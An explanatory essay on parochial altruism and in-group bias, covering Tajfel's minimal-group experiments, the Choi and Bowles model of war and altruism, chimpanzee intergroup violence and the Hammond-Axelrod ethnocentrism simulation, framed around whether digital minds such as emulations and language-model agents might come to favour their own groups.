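# Parochial altruism and in-group bias among digital minds

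## What parochial altruism is, and which digital minds are in question

Parochial altruism is the willingness to sacrifice one's own interests for the good of one's group while neglecting or harming outsiders. A soldier who risks his life for his country may show it. A football fan who gives up money to enrich fellow fans at a rival club's expense may show it too, though with much less at stake. Psychologists, economists and anthropologists study the pattern in people. Digital minds are minds that run as software, whether or not they are conscious. If they come to exist in large numbers, with some freedom to act, they might form groups and treat outsiders as people often do. The evidence so far comes from people and, more recently, from language models. The digital minds that would most resemble human brains do not exist yet, so any claim about them is inference.

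### The minimal-group experiments

People need very little prompting to favour a group. The standard demonstration is a set of experiments that the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues ran in Bristol around 1970. According to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, the subjects were 64 boys aged 14 and 15 who went to the same school and already knew each other. The boys either guessed the number of dots projected on a screen or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy privately that he belonged with the overestimators or the underestimators, or with the Klee group or the Kandinsky group. They had actually assigned the boys at random, as Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas explain in *Minimal Group Effect*.

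Each boy then worked through a booklet of payoff tables, and in each table he picked one way of splitting money between two other boys. He knew them only by code number and group, for instance member 51 of his own group and member 33 of the other, and he could never award anything to himself. The members of a group did nothing together, and the two groups had no past quarrel or conflicting interests. A group like this, based on an arbitrary label with no shared history or interests, is called a minimal group.

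The boys favoured their own group anyway. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, count fairness as an influential strategy too. But when a boy had to choose between the largest sum for his own group and the largest lead over the other group, he tended to choose the lead. In one table, he could give both recipients 13 points. A boy who instead chose 8 for his own side and 3 for the other gave up five of his group's points to finish five ahead.

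Psychologists were surprised because the leading account of group hostility, realistic conflict theory, traced it to real clashes of interest. Muzafer Sherif had supported that theory with field studies at holiday camps, where he set groups of boys against each other in contests that only one side could win. Tajfel had meant his minimal set-up as a baseline free of discrimination, to which he would add conditions until discrimination appeared, but participants discriminated even at the baseline. According to the summary of his 1970 Scientific American article, *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, "the mere fact of division into groups" is apparently enough to cause discrimination. Michael Billig and Tajfel later found the same bias when they told participants that their groups had been assigned by chance, so it cannot depend on a belief that people who share a taste for Klee are alike.

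Half a century later, the effect has been found well outside Bristol. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, tested 1,850 people and found favouritism between laboratory-made groups in every country, though its size varied a good deal. Participants repeatedly chose between keeping more for themselves and giving up a little so that another player gained more. The odds of the generous choice were about four and a half times higher when the other player belonged to their own group. However, these groups were slightly more than minimal, because each participant had first competed against an out-group member for a bonus, a step the researchers added to make the groups matter.

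Critics have long suspected that participants do what they think the experimenter wants. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) makes a version of this argument, noting that the design rules out merit, need and past dealings, which guide most allocation in real life, and leaves people with little except the group label to go on. Tajfel and Turner had already pointed out that, in reports after the sessions, only a tiny minority showed any idea of the hypothesis, and even they did not always act on it. They also argued that if a mere hint was enough to cause competition, critics must explain why the same hint did not lead both groups to cooperate and get as much money as possible from the experimenters. That is a good reply, but it leaves open why the boys competed. They may have learned that groups are supposed to compete, or the bias may have deeper roots, and these data cannot settle which.

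### Favouring one's own without hating others

In-group favouritism means treating members of one's own group better than outsiders. Out-group hostility is a willingness to make outsiders worse off even when one gains nothing by it. An older tradition held that each leads to the other. William Graham Sumner wrote in 1906 that brotherhood inside the group and warlikeness outside it "all grow together".

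Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argued that people can favor their own group without being hostile to outsiders. Her most striking evidence is her study with Donald Campbell of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa. Almost all of the groups rated themselves above every other group on traits such as trustworthiness and honesty, but the correlation between how highly a group thought of itself and how much distance it kept from outsiders was essentially zero. Brewer also points to minimal-group experiments in which bias toward one's own group nearly vanished when people handed out costs or other bad outcomes instead of money. This laboratory finding is shakier. According to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, a few later studies confirm a difference between handing out gains and handing out losses, but others find none.

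The boys in Tajfel's experiments were giving away the experimenters' money, so they showed favouritism but not altruism. John Turner's variant came closer to showing altruism. His participants split an award between themselves and an anonymous other person, and they kept relatively less when that person was in the same meaningless group.

Böhm (2016), in *Intuitive Participation in Aggressive Intergroup Conflict*, proposed two terms for behaviour that involves a personal sacrifice: weak parochial altruism, where goodwill towards outsiders is merely missing, and strong parochial altruism, where there is ill will. Some writers also use "parochial altruism" for the theory that kindness within groups and aggression between them evolved together, which Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, trace back to Darwin. One can accept that people behave this way without accepting the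 theory.

### A formula for the two attitudes

Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, write an agent's preferences as a sum:

u = x + αx_i + γx_o

Here x is the agent's own payoff, x_i is that of a representative in-group member, and x_o is that of a representative out-group member. The weight α (alpha) is how much the agent cares about the in-group member relative to itself. It is zero for a selfish agent, positive for an altruistic one and negative for a spiteful one. The weight γ (gamma) is the equivalent for the out-group member.

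An agent with γ = α is a universalist, who cares about outsiders as much as about its own group. If γ is below α but not negative, the agent is weakly parochial. If γ is negative, the agent is strongly parochial and counts an outsider's loss as a gain. An agent with γ above α prefers outsiders, which Böhm and colleagues call xenial. A parochial altruist needs both a positive α and a γ below α. An agent with α = 0 and γ = −0.3 doesn't qualify, because it is hostile to outsiders but makes no sacrifices for anybody.

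Take an agent with α = 0.5 who can pay 2 to give the in-group 6. The act is worth −2 + 0.5 × 6 = +1, whatever γ happens to be, so the agent does it. Now suppose that the same act also costs the out-group 6. Its value becomes 1 − 6γ:

| Agent (α = 0.5) | γ | Helps in-group only | Helps in-group and harms out-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalist | 0.5 | +1 | −2 |
| Weakly parochial | 0.2 | +1 | −0.2 |
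| Weakly parochial | 0.1 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Strongly parochial | −0.3 | +1 | +2.8 |

The agent with γ = 0.1 cares slightly about outsiders but still harms them, because the harmful act also benefits its own group. An agent with γ above 1/6 would not. Harming outsiders is therefore poor evidence of hostility. A better test is to offer the harmful act and the harmless one together, since only an agent with a negative γ would prefer the harmful one.

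In Tajfel's tables the boy's own payoff is not at stake, so under this formula he would choose 8 points for his own group and 3 for the other over 13 for each only if γ is below −α/2. For any boy who cares about his own group, that is strong parochialism. Yet by Brewer's account, people in minimal groups are reluctant to impose costs on outsiders. The formula can't represent this reluctance, because withholding ten points from an outsider and taking ten points away have the same effect in it. If people do treat the two differently, a γ estimated from how they divide gains may badly overstate how much harm they would do.

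Selfishness can also distort measurements of γ, because a wholly selfish person gives as little as possible to everyone and so looks unbiased. To avoid this, Böhm and colleagues fixed each participant's own pay and had them divide money between an in-group member and an out-group member. Across their five studies, 94% of the measurements fell into four types, none of them strongly parochial.

### Two games for telling the motives apart

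Researchers study behaviour under conflict with the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, in which two teams, typically of three, compete. Every player receives some tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a pool that pays the player's own team and takes from the other. Suppose a kept token is worth 2, and a contributed token pays 1 to each member of the contributor's team, including the contributor, and takes 1 from each rival. Each contributed token then leaves the contributor 1 worse off and the team as a whole 1 better off, so each player would like the others to do the contributing. If all six players start with ten tokens and contribute everything, each gains 30, loses 30 and ends with nothing, whereas each would have had 20 if they had all kept their tokens.

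Contributing thus costs the player tokens, helps their team and harms the other team in a single move. This makes it hard to infer a player's motive from what they contribute, because either a large α or a negative γ could lead to the same contribution.

In 2008 Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv introduced a version with a peaceful option, called the intergroup prisoner's dilemma–maximizing difference game. It adds a second pool that pays the player's own team just as much but doesn't affect the other team, so a player who only wants to help teammates can do so without harming rivals. Böhm suggests comparing how much a player puts in each pool. Putting more in the harmful pool points to ill will towards the other team, equal amounts point to indifference, and putting less in the harmful pool points to some goodwill.

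When the peaceful option is available, players generally put little into the harmful pool. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues got them to put in more by first wearing down their self-control with a difficult attention task. Even then, as Böhm points out, players put more into the peaceful pool than the harmful one, so on this reading they had become less friendly to outsiders but not hostile. Rusch and colleagues describe one exception, an experiment by Cacault and co-workers in which players benefited their own team at the expense of a defenceless one, although they could have achieved the same without hurting it. Neither game lets players help the other team, so the results don't show how far their goodwill would have extended.

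### Three kinds of digital mind

The formula's weights, α and γ, summarise choices, so an experimenter can estimate them for any agent that chooses among payoffs, whether or not it has a brain or feels anything. If software has a γ below its α, the cause depends on how people built it.

An emulation is a digital mind made by copying the structure and function of a particular brain. Nobody has yet emulated a human being. A faithful copy would have the person's brain circuits and everything they had learned, so if the person was parochial, the emulation would presumably start out parochial too, even if nobody intended it.

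Brain-inspired minds would use some of the brain's principles or circuits without copying any particular brain, so what they inherit would depend on what their designers choose to copy. Designers who copied only the layout of the visual system would have little reason to expect group loyalty, but copying the mechanisms of social attachment and threat detection might produce it as a by-product. This is guesswork for now, because no such mind exists.

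Language-model agents do exist, in very large numbers. They are programs that act through a model trained mainly on human text. That text is full of people praising their own side and disparaging the other, so a model that learns to continue it can learn this pattern too, even without circuits for loyalty copied from a brain. Further training may weaken or strengthen the pattern. Researchers have already run versions of Tajfel's test on language models.

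The dispute over why Tajfel's boys favoured their own group affects which digital minds are likely to share the bias. If the boys had learned that this is what groups do, the lesson is probably in written text, and a language model can pick it up. If the bias comes from evolved mechanisms in the brain, text contains only traces of it, and an emulation would be more likely to inherit it. Both explanations could be partly true. Either way, a result on language-model agents is weak evidence about emulations, and the experiments on people are more relevant to emulations than to any other software.

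Digital minds would also need some basis for dividing into groups, such as lineage, architecture or owner. A lineage is all the copies and modified descendants of one original digital mind, an architecture is the underlying design on which a mind runs, and an owner is the person, company or state that controls it. Minds that share one of these may differ in another. If two firms each run copies of the same model, those copies belong to one lineage but have different owners. A firm that runs two unrelated models owns minds from two lineages. Emulations of two different people could share an architecture without sharing a lineage.

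Any of these can work as a group boundary only if agents can see a tag, a mark by which they sort others into groups. In Bristol the tag was a group name beside a code number, and for software it might be a model name in a message or a cryptographic signature. A label effect is the favouritism that the tag produces alone, and a history effect is the further favouritism that comes from having observed how the groups behaved. Tajfel's boys had only the tag to go on, but agents whose owners compete for the same customers would soon have a history as well.

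## How war between groups could favour self-sacrifice and hostility together

If Tajfel's boys were acting on an evolved bias, it is hard to see how that bias evolved. A person who gives something up to help the group ends up with less than the members who take the help and give nothing. A person who is hostile to outsiders loses chances to trade with them, ally with them or turn to them in a bad year. People with neither habit should do better, have more children and eventually replace the rest.

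*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, by the economists Choi and Bowles (2007), presents what is probably the best-known model of parochial altruism. They argued that altruism and hostility each lose out alone but can spread together, because hostility brings on wars and self-sacrifice helps to win them. Some earlier models assumed that groups fight, but in this one the amount of war depends on what kinds of people the groups contain.

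### Four types of people and two kinds of selection

The model is a computer simulation of foragers as they may have lived before about 7,000 years ago. Each simulated person has two hypothetical genes. One makes its bearer altruistic or not, and the other makes its bearer parochial or tolerant, which gives four types:

| Type | Pays for the group's shared good | Gains from peaceful contact with outsiders | Fights in wars |
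|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | No | No |
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No |

"Parochial" here means hostile to outsiders, so the model's parochial altruists resemble the strong form of parochial altruism, in which γ is negative. Parochial non-altruists are also hostile, but they will not risk death for the group.

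Both habits leave the individual worse off. Each altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members of the group share equally, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. Whenever two groups meet in peace, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group. If half of the other group is tolerant, a parochial person misses out on 0.013. Within any one group, then, tolerant non-altruists never do worse than the other types and usually do better, and they have the most children. Selection within groups would eliminate parochial altruists if nothing opposed it.

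Parochial altruists can lose ground inside every group and still become more common in the population as a whole because of selective extinction. Groups with many fighters tend to win wars, and the winners' children replace the people who died on the losing side.

The simulation starts with 20 groups of 26 people, all of them tolerant non-altruists, and the other types appear through mutation. The 26 are the members of a single generation. With the other generations included, a group would have about 78 members, roughly three foraging bands. Each generation goes through the same steps:

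1. Every group meets another group, either peacefully or with hostility, and some hostile meetings become wars.
2. Children of the winning group replace the dead.
3. The members of each group produce and share their common good.
4. Members pair up at random within the group and have children. Those with higher payoffs are more likely to become parents.
5. The parents die, and 25% of the new generation moves to randomly chosen groups.

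Choi and Bowles made several modelling choices that work against their hypothesis. A child inherits each gene independently, so the child of a parochial altruist and a tolerant non-altruist is equally likely to be any of the four types. Altruists do not seek out other altruists as mates. The number of places in a group is also fixed, so a highly cooperative group cannot outgrow its neighbours and has to conquer them instead.

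### One encounter, step by step

Suppose 60% of group A's members are tolerant and 50% of group B's are. If the groups meet, the chance of a peaceful meeting is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, as if each group sent one random member and both had to be tolerant. The chance of hostility is therefore 0.7. In a hostile meeting nobody gains from contact, not even the tolerant members.

Hostility leads to war only if one side is stronger. The probability that a hostile meeting becomes a war is the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. If these shares are 35% in A and 15% in B, that probability is 0.2. With a 0.7 chance that the meeting is hostile, the overall chance of war is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

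According to the published outline of the program, *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), the stronger group wins with probability ½ + ½ × 0.2 = 0.6. Otherwise the war ends in a draw, so the weaker group can never win. Whatever the outcome, each fighter on either side has a 14% chance of dying. In a typical war, group A loses one or two of its roughly nine fighters, and group B loses at most one of its roughly four.

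If A wins, B's losses are far worse. The losers' death rate is 2.5 times the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters, here 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so half of B's civilians and half of its surviving fighters die. That is about 13 of 26 people, and children of A's members take their places.

With the same numbers, the two kinds of selection work against each other. A fighter in A has a 0.14 × 0.14 chance of dying in this encounter, or about 2%, while A's non-fighters run no risk, so inside A it is better not to fight. But a non-fighter in B has a 0.14 × 0.6 × 0.5 chance of dying, or 4.2%, so it is much safer to live among many fighters than among few.

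If A and B had equal shares of fighters, the difference would be zero and they would never go to war, however hostile they were. Choi and Bowles included this rule because humans and other primates tend to avoid costly fights with opponents of equal strength. Since only unequal groups fight, parochial altruists mostly go to war against groups with fewer parochial altruists, and the group-mates who benefit from their sacrifice are disproportionately parochial altruists too. This lets the trait spread even though no agent in the simulation prefers to associate with its own type.

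### Peace, war and the jumps between them

Choi and Bowles found that, over tens of thousands of generations, the population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, parochial altruists make up 4% of the population on average, and 24% of encounters are hostile. In the warlike state, they make up two-thirds of the population, and three-quarters of encounters are hostile.

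Each state tends to sustain itself. When most meetings between groups are peaceful, tolerant people gain repeatedly from contact, and hostile people fall behind. When most meetings are hostile, tolerant people rarely gain anything, so parochial people give up little, and a group whose share of fighters falls is more likely to be attacked.

In the model's warlike state, war kills 3.6% of the population per generation. Choi and Bowles cite an estimate for real foragers, based on archaeology and ethnography, that is more than three times as high, so the model does not need implausibly many deaths. War is most frequent when parochial altruists make up 40% to 70% of the population, because groups then differ most in strength. Above that range, most groups have many fighters, so few expect an easy victory. Under the model's rules, a population made up only of parochial altruists would be hostile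 at every meeting but would never fight.

Chance moves the population from one state to the other. An unusual run of battles, migrations and mutations can push it past a tipping point, after which selection completes the change. The change from peace to war can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, and the population can also change from war to peace.

Larger groups and more migration both reduce the share of parochial altruists and the number of war deaths. A small group can easily end up with an unusual number of fighters by chance, but large groups all come out close to the average, and migration evens out whatever differences remain. Without differences between groups, there are few wars and little for selective extinction to act on. The owners of a software population might be able to choose these conditions, which foragers could hardly do. Killing more of the losers'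 civilians makes parochial altruists more common. Plausible changes to the costs and benefits of altruism matter much less.

### Objections to the genetic reading

Choi and Bowles wrote that there is no evidence that their two hypothetical genes exist. They said they had shown only how a warlike predisposition could have evolved, if there is one. According to Böhm and colleagues, most scholars now consider even this biological interpretation implausible, because critics have rebutted the extra assumptions that tie the model to human prehistory.

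Some critics question whether the fighters are really sacrificing themselves. Rusch (2014), in *The evolutionary interplay of intergroup conflict and altruism in humans*, warned of two pitfalls in interpreting such models: fighters may benefit directly, and the assumptions about conflict may implicitly make group members close relatives.

The encounter between A and B shows how a direct benefit can arise. If one of B's parochial non-altruists becomes a fighter, B's share of fighters rises from 15% to about 19%, which makes war less likely and defeat less deadly. The risk of death for B's civilians falls from 4.2% to 2.7%. The new fighter's own risk also falls, from 4.2% to 3.9%, despite the fighting. Choi and Bowles had allowed for such benefits. They found that in most states of the population a person who became a parochial altruist would still lose more overall than the cost of contributing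 to the shared good, so direct benefits reduce the sacrifice in some cases but do not show that it is absent.

The objection about relatedness is harder to dismiss. After a defeat, about half of B's members are children of a single group, A, and so share more ancestors than a random set of foragers would. Sacrificing for them is partly ordinary help for kin, which biologists can explain without a theory of war. Choi and Bowles anticipated this, noting that their groups are large and that migration and mating are random. Those conditions rule out a preference for kin, but not the relatedness that conquest creates.

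The model also works only if ancestral wars were frequent and deadly enough, and researchers disagree about whether they were. In *The controversial origins of war and peace*, Glowacki (2024) describes "deep rooters", who think war is at least as old as our species, and "shallow rooters", who think it arose recently, mainly with settled life and farming. In a much-cited 2013 study on the shallow side, Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 killings in 21 mobile forager societies and classed only 34% as killings between groups.

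Glowacki objects that Fry and Söderberg counted a society as having no war deaths if its ethnographer described raids without saying how many people died. They recorded none for the Andaman Islanders, although the source describes dawn attacks on sleeping camps. Broader surveys have found war in about 90% of forager societies. Glowacki concludes that small-scale war is older than farming, and that cooperation across group boundaries is equally part of human history. This convincingly answers the claim that foragers were peaceful, but it supports the genetic reading less than one might expect, because the model depends on how many people war killed and the surveys measure how widespread it was.

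*A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies* shows how war can also evolve without altruism. In it, groups go to war even though every individual does whatever maximises their own reproductive success. Its predictions fit the broad patterns of archaeology and ethnography well, so evidence of ancient warfare does not by itself favour Choi and Bowles's account over this one.

These objections do not rule out a cultural reading of the model, in which altruism and parochialism are preferences that people acquire and pass on, and which can change within a lifetime or a few generations. In *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, Silva and Mace describe one possible mechanism, in which customs that help a group in conflict spread as that group conquers and absorbs its rivals. Choi and Bowles themselves thought a cultural extension would be essential for drawing conclusions about people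 today, because teaching and accident can easily redirect human parochialism.

### Testing the model on people in conflict

Böhm and colleagues set out to test the cultural reading. Besides scoring parochialism with the money-division task described earlier, they scored altruism by having each participant divide money between themselves and another person, usually a member of their own group. They ran five studies with 1,121 participants in all:

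| Study | Participants | Groups | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 German students, tested twice | Engineering and business faculties | Both scores were fairly stable over two weeks |
| 2 | 193 German football fans | Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 | Both scores predicted who would pay to help their own side and harm the rivals |
| 3 | 425 Americans | Democrats and Republicans | Both scores again predicted harmful contributions, but weakly |
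| 4 | 111 Nyangatom men in Ethiopia | Nyangatom and a hostile neighbouring group | Men near the border were more altruistic but no more parochial |
| 5 | 236 Americans | The pairs of groups that each person saw as most and least in conflict | People were more parochial in the high-conflict pair but equally altruistic in both |

The first three studies support the model's assumption that altruism and parochialism are separate preferences and that each contributes to conflict. But the two scores, together with age and gender, explained only 12% of the variation in the football fans' contributions and 4% in the Americans' harmful ones.

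Unexpectedly, more altruistic people tended to be less parochial in every sample except the Nyangatom. Across all the measurements, people were generous and treated both groups alike in 43% of cases, and were generous and weakly parochial in only 14%. The model does not require the two traits to occur together in individuals, but these figures suggest that parochial altruists are a minority even among football fans and partisans.

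The last two studies tested the model's prediction that living with conflict makes people both more altruistic towards their group and more parochial. Böhm and colleagues studied the Nyangatom, a small-scale society whose members often fight neighbouring peoples over livestock. They compared 61 men from a region near the Kenyan border, where nine raids had killed 15 people in 18 months, with 50 men from an interior region that had seen no raids in that time. In the border region, 54% of the men had taken part in violent conflict during the previous six months, compared with 16% in the interior.

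As predicted, the border men gave more to other Nyangatom than the interior men did, by a moderate 0.4 standard deviations. But the two groups were almost equally parochial. This may be partly because 100 of the 111 men fell into the weakly parochial class, which left little room for a difference. The interior men may also have felt the conflict just as keenly from a distance. Nobody assigned the men to live where they did, so the border men may have differed in other ways from the start.

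Many Nyangatom were only weakly parochial, which is striking because the researchers had asked about a specific hostile group and most Nyangatom have been directly affected by the violence, for example by having a relative killed or injured. If strong parochialism were a normal product of war, one would expect to find it here. People seem able to wage war with considerable loyalty to their own group and little desire to harm outsiders for its own sake, at least as measured by how they divide money.

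The fifth study is the hardest to reconcile with the original model. Each participant chose a side in five pairings, such as Christians and Muslims or meat-eaters and non-meat-eaters, and rated the level of conflict in each. The same person was more parochial in the pairing with the most perceived conflict than in the one with the least. The effect was small (0.14 standard deviations), but the original model can't explain it, because it assumes that a person with the parochial gene is equally hostile to every other group.

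Outside these studies, conflict does not always make people more generous, even to their own group. Rusch and colleagues describe Silva and Mace's fieldwork in Northern Ireland before, during and after an outbreak of violence between the two communities. During the violence, people gave less to charities linked to their own community, as well as to neutral charities and those linked to the other community.

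### What chimpanzees add

Chimpanzees also fight in groups, though they have no ethnic labels or ideologies. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues, 2022) reviews decades of observation. Males, many of them unrelated, silently patrol the edges of their territory together and sometimes kill neighbours they find there. Like the groups in the Choi and Bowles model, they avoid evenly matched fights. Experiments with recorded calls suggest that a party will take on intruders when it outnumbers them by about 1.5 to 1. Only about a quarter of encounters involve physical contact.

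A group that defeats its neighbours can gain a large reproductive advantage. The Ngogo chimpanzees of Kibale National Park in Uganda killed 21 neighbours and enlarged their territory by 22%, according to Arizona State University's *Lethal aggression, territorial expansion in wild chimpanzees lead to more births* (2025). The females had 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after. An infant's chance of dying before age three fell from 41% to 8%. The researchers checked whether more plentiful fruit could explain the change, but the supply in the old part of the territory had stayed level or dropped slightly.

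This is good evidence that a group can gain from killing its neighbours, as the model requires, but it is not evidence of altruism. A male who attacks only when his side outnumbers the other takes a modest risk, and he may well have offspring who will eat the extra food. Ngogo males with many offspring in the group were more likely to go on patrol. Lemoine and colleagues found no evidence of self-sacrifice in the conflicts of non-human animals, so they write of "parochial cooperation" and avoid the word "altruism".

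Some anthropologists doubt that killing between chimpanzee groups is natural behaviour at all. In *Born to Live*, Brian Ferguson argued that people cause these deadly conflicts by intensifying the competition for food and by other disruption. In a summary of his later book in Horgan's *Anthropologist Demolishes Claim That War Is in Our Genes*, he counts only two war-like series of killings in a combined total of nearly 500 years of field observation across all sites.

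Glowacki reports that data from every long-term chimpanzee field site show no link between the level of aggression and human impact. *Chimp-Violence Researchers Respond to Criticism on Cross-Check*, a reply in Scientific American by the scientists who made that comparison, adds that chimpanzees could not have experienced this kind of disturbance for most of their evolutionary history. Glowacki also notes that war-like killing can shape a species even if it is rare, as predation does. Ferguson's count usefully corrects the picture of chimpanzees as constantly at war, but the comparison across sites is the better test of what causes the killing, and it is evidence against his explanation.

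A newer case strengthens the argument that human disturbance is not needed. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Ngogo group has permanently split. According to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*, two clusters began to avoid each other in 2015, a year after the deaths of several males who may have held the community together. By 2018 they were separate groups, the Western with 83 members and the Central with 107. Over the next six years the smaller Western group killed seven adult males and 17 infants from the Central group. Researchers had never fed these chimpanzees, but they had fed those at Gombe in Tanzania, where the only earlier reported split occurred.

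Some of the dead had once been companions of the group that killed them. *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?* (Dunn, 2026) describes two males, Garrison and Morton, who were friends before the split. Garrison ended up in the Western group and Morton in the Central group, and Western chimpanzees killed Morton in 2024. A fixed trait of hostility to outsiders, like the one in the Choi and Bowles model, can explain why chimpanzees attack strangers, but not how a familiar animal becomes an outsider. Aaron Sandel, who led the study, suggests that changing relationships can be enough to divide a community, and that ethnicity and religion may matter less in human conflicts than people assume. One split is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and Sandel cautions against calling the split a civil war.

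Lethal conflict varies a great deal even among chimpanzees. Lemoine and colleagues note that killings between groups are much more common in eastern than in western populations, and that observers have never recorded one at two western sites, Bossou and Fongoli. According to Glowacki, researchers have not reported any killings between groups of bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are. At one site, 35% of meetings between bonobo groups involved physical aggression. But members of different groups also groom each other and share food, and even during these friendly meetings most bonobos spend their time with their own group.

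## How in-group cooperation arises without war

In Choi and Bowles's model, altruism survives because groups with many altruistic fighters win wars. But people and even very simple programs also come to favour their own group when there is no fighting. One explanation is that agents inherit both a visible mark and a habit of helping others who have it, so their help mostly reaches relatives. Another is that people help those they expect to help them in return, and they expect this mainly from their own group. Neither explanation depends on hostility to outsiders, so a population of digital minds could become parochial even if it had never had an enemy.

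### Four colours on a grid

The best-known simulation of inherited tags is Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006). Its agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, whose edges wrap round so that every cell has four neighbours. An agent cannot move and remembers nothing. It has one of four colours, which serve as tags, and it can see whether a neighbour's colour matches its own. It also inherits two rules, one for neighbours of its own colour and one for everybody else, and each rule is either to help or not to help. That makes four strategies:

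| Strategy | Helps its own colour | Helps other colours |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Yes | No |
| Humanitarian | Yes | Yes |
| Egoist | No | No |
| Traitor | No | Yes |

Agents cannot harm one another. An ethnocentric agent just withholds help from outsiders, so only the weak form of parochial altruism can evolve here.

The grid starts out empty, and every round has the same steps:

1. A newcomer with a random colour and random rules lands in an empty cell.
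2. Every agent begins with a 12% chance of reproducing and deals once with each neighbour. Helping a neighbour lowers the helper's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the neighbour's by 3.
3. Agents take turns, in random order, to reproduce. An offspring needs an empty cell next to its parent. It inherits the parent's colour and rules, each of which has a 0.5% chance of mutating.
4. Each agent has a 10% chance of dying.

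Two neighbours who help each other gain 2 points each, but either would gain 3 by taking help and giving none. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a population that mixes freely, egoists, who help no one, outcompete those who help.

Egoists usually lose to ethnocentric agents on the grid. For example, an ethnocentric agent at the edge of its cluster might have three ethnocentric neighbours of its own colour and one egoist neighbour of another colour. The three neighbours' help raises the agent's chance of reproducing by 9 percentage points, and helping them lowers it by 3. The agent and the egoist don't help each other. The agent's chance is therefore 12 + 9 − 3 = 18%, while the egoist, whose other neighbours are also egoists, stays at 12%. When a cell near the border becomes empty, the ethnocentric agent is more likely to fill it with its offspring, so its cluster gradually expands.

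The same calculation works for other borders. In the table below, each agent has three neighbours of its own colour and strategy and one of a different colour. The last column shows the results if a helper loses 2 points instead of 1.

| Agents facing each other | Chances at the standard cost | Chances at double the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric and egoist | 18% and 12% | 15% and 12% |
| Humanitarian and egoist | 17% and 15% | 13% and 15% |
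| Ethnocentric and humanitarian | 21% and 17% | 18% and 13% |
| Humanitarian and humanitarian | 20% and 20% | 16% and 16% |
| Ethnocentric and ethnocentric | 18% and 18% | 15% and 15% |

At the standard cost of helping, humanitarians can compete with egoists. They do worse against ethnocentrics, who accept help from humanitarians in other groups and give none back. But everyone is better off in a population of humanitarians than in one of ethnocentrics. When the simulation allows only one strategy, humanitarians fill about 1,707 of the 2,500 cells, ethnocentrics fill about 1,615, and egoists fill only 659.

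With all the strategies present, Hammond and Axelrod found that 76% of agents ended up ethnocentric and 74% of behaviour was cooperative. Cooperation was this common despite the discrimination because offspring settle beside their parents, so the colours form clusters and fewer than a fifth of dealings are between agents of different colours.

Humanitarians do as well as ethnocentrics for roughly the first 300 rounds, while the grid has plenty of empty space and most agents meet only their own kind. In one set of 50 runs, humanitarians clearly led in 16 at this stage. Ethnocentrics came to dominate in all 50 after the grid filled up and clusters of agents came into contact.

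Hammond and Axelrod also doubled the amount by which helping lowers an agent's chance of reproducing. Cooperation then fell to 56% when agents could tell colours apart, and to 14% when they could not. The difference is so large because agents that cannot see colours have to treat everyone alike, so the cooperators among them behave like humanitarians. Under the doubled penalty, a humanitarian on the border has a 13% chance of reproducing, while the egoist opposite has 15%. An ethnocentric agent in the same position still does better than the egoist, with a 15% chance against 12%.

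### Colours or close relatives

In *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One's Children Close Fuels It*, Kaznatcheev and Shultz removed parts of the model to test whether the colours create the cooperation. In one version they took away the colours. In another they kept the colours but put each offspring in a random cell, and in a third they took away the colours and placed offspring randomly. They ran these versions and the original 30 times each at six levels of benefit.

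When offspring landed in random cells, cooperation never rose much, with or without colours. When offspring stayed near their parents, it rose quickly, and for roughly the first 300 rounds it rose about as high without colours as with them. Once the grid was full, cooperation held steady with colours and declined without them. So living near one's parents produces the cooperation, and the colours help to maintain it once strangers are close by.

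Living near parents matters because it brings cooperators together. An agent among its siblings is treated the way it treats them, whereas in a mixed population an egoist is as likely as anyone else to meet a cooperator and gains more from the meeting. Colour adds a little information about whether a neighbour is of the same kind. Four colours and four strategies make 16 kinds of agent, so a neighbour of another colour must belong to one of 12 kinds, none of which is the agent's own.

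Agents have less need of that information when the recipient gains much more from help than the helper loses. As a rule of thumb, Kaznatcheev and Shultz say that if the recipient gains k times what the helper loses, the helper's own kind comes out ahead as long as at least one in every k agents it helps is of that kind. Cooperation in the versions with and without colours differed by more than 40 percentage points when k was two, but by less than 10 when k was four.

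*The Geography of Ethnocentrism* reports in its abstract that higher levels of cooperation evolve when groups are removed from the Hammond and Axelrod model. This differs somewhat from Kaznatcheev and Shultz's finding that colours helped cooperation or made little difference. Both results, however, undermine the idea that agents need group favouritism to cooperate at all.

A more basic objection is that the model may be about kinship rather than groups. On this grid, a neighbour of the same colour is a relative 89% of the time, and a neighbouring relative has the same colour 95% of the time. Because colour tracks kinship so closely, an ethnocentric agent is mostly helping relatives who carry the same inherited rules, which biologists call kin selection. The boys in Tajfel's experiments, by contrast, favoured others who shared only a random label with them. The simulation shows how a crude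 mark can guide help to kin, but it does not explain why people respond to marks that carry no information about kinship.

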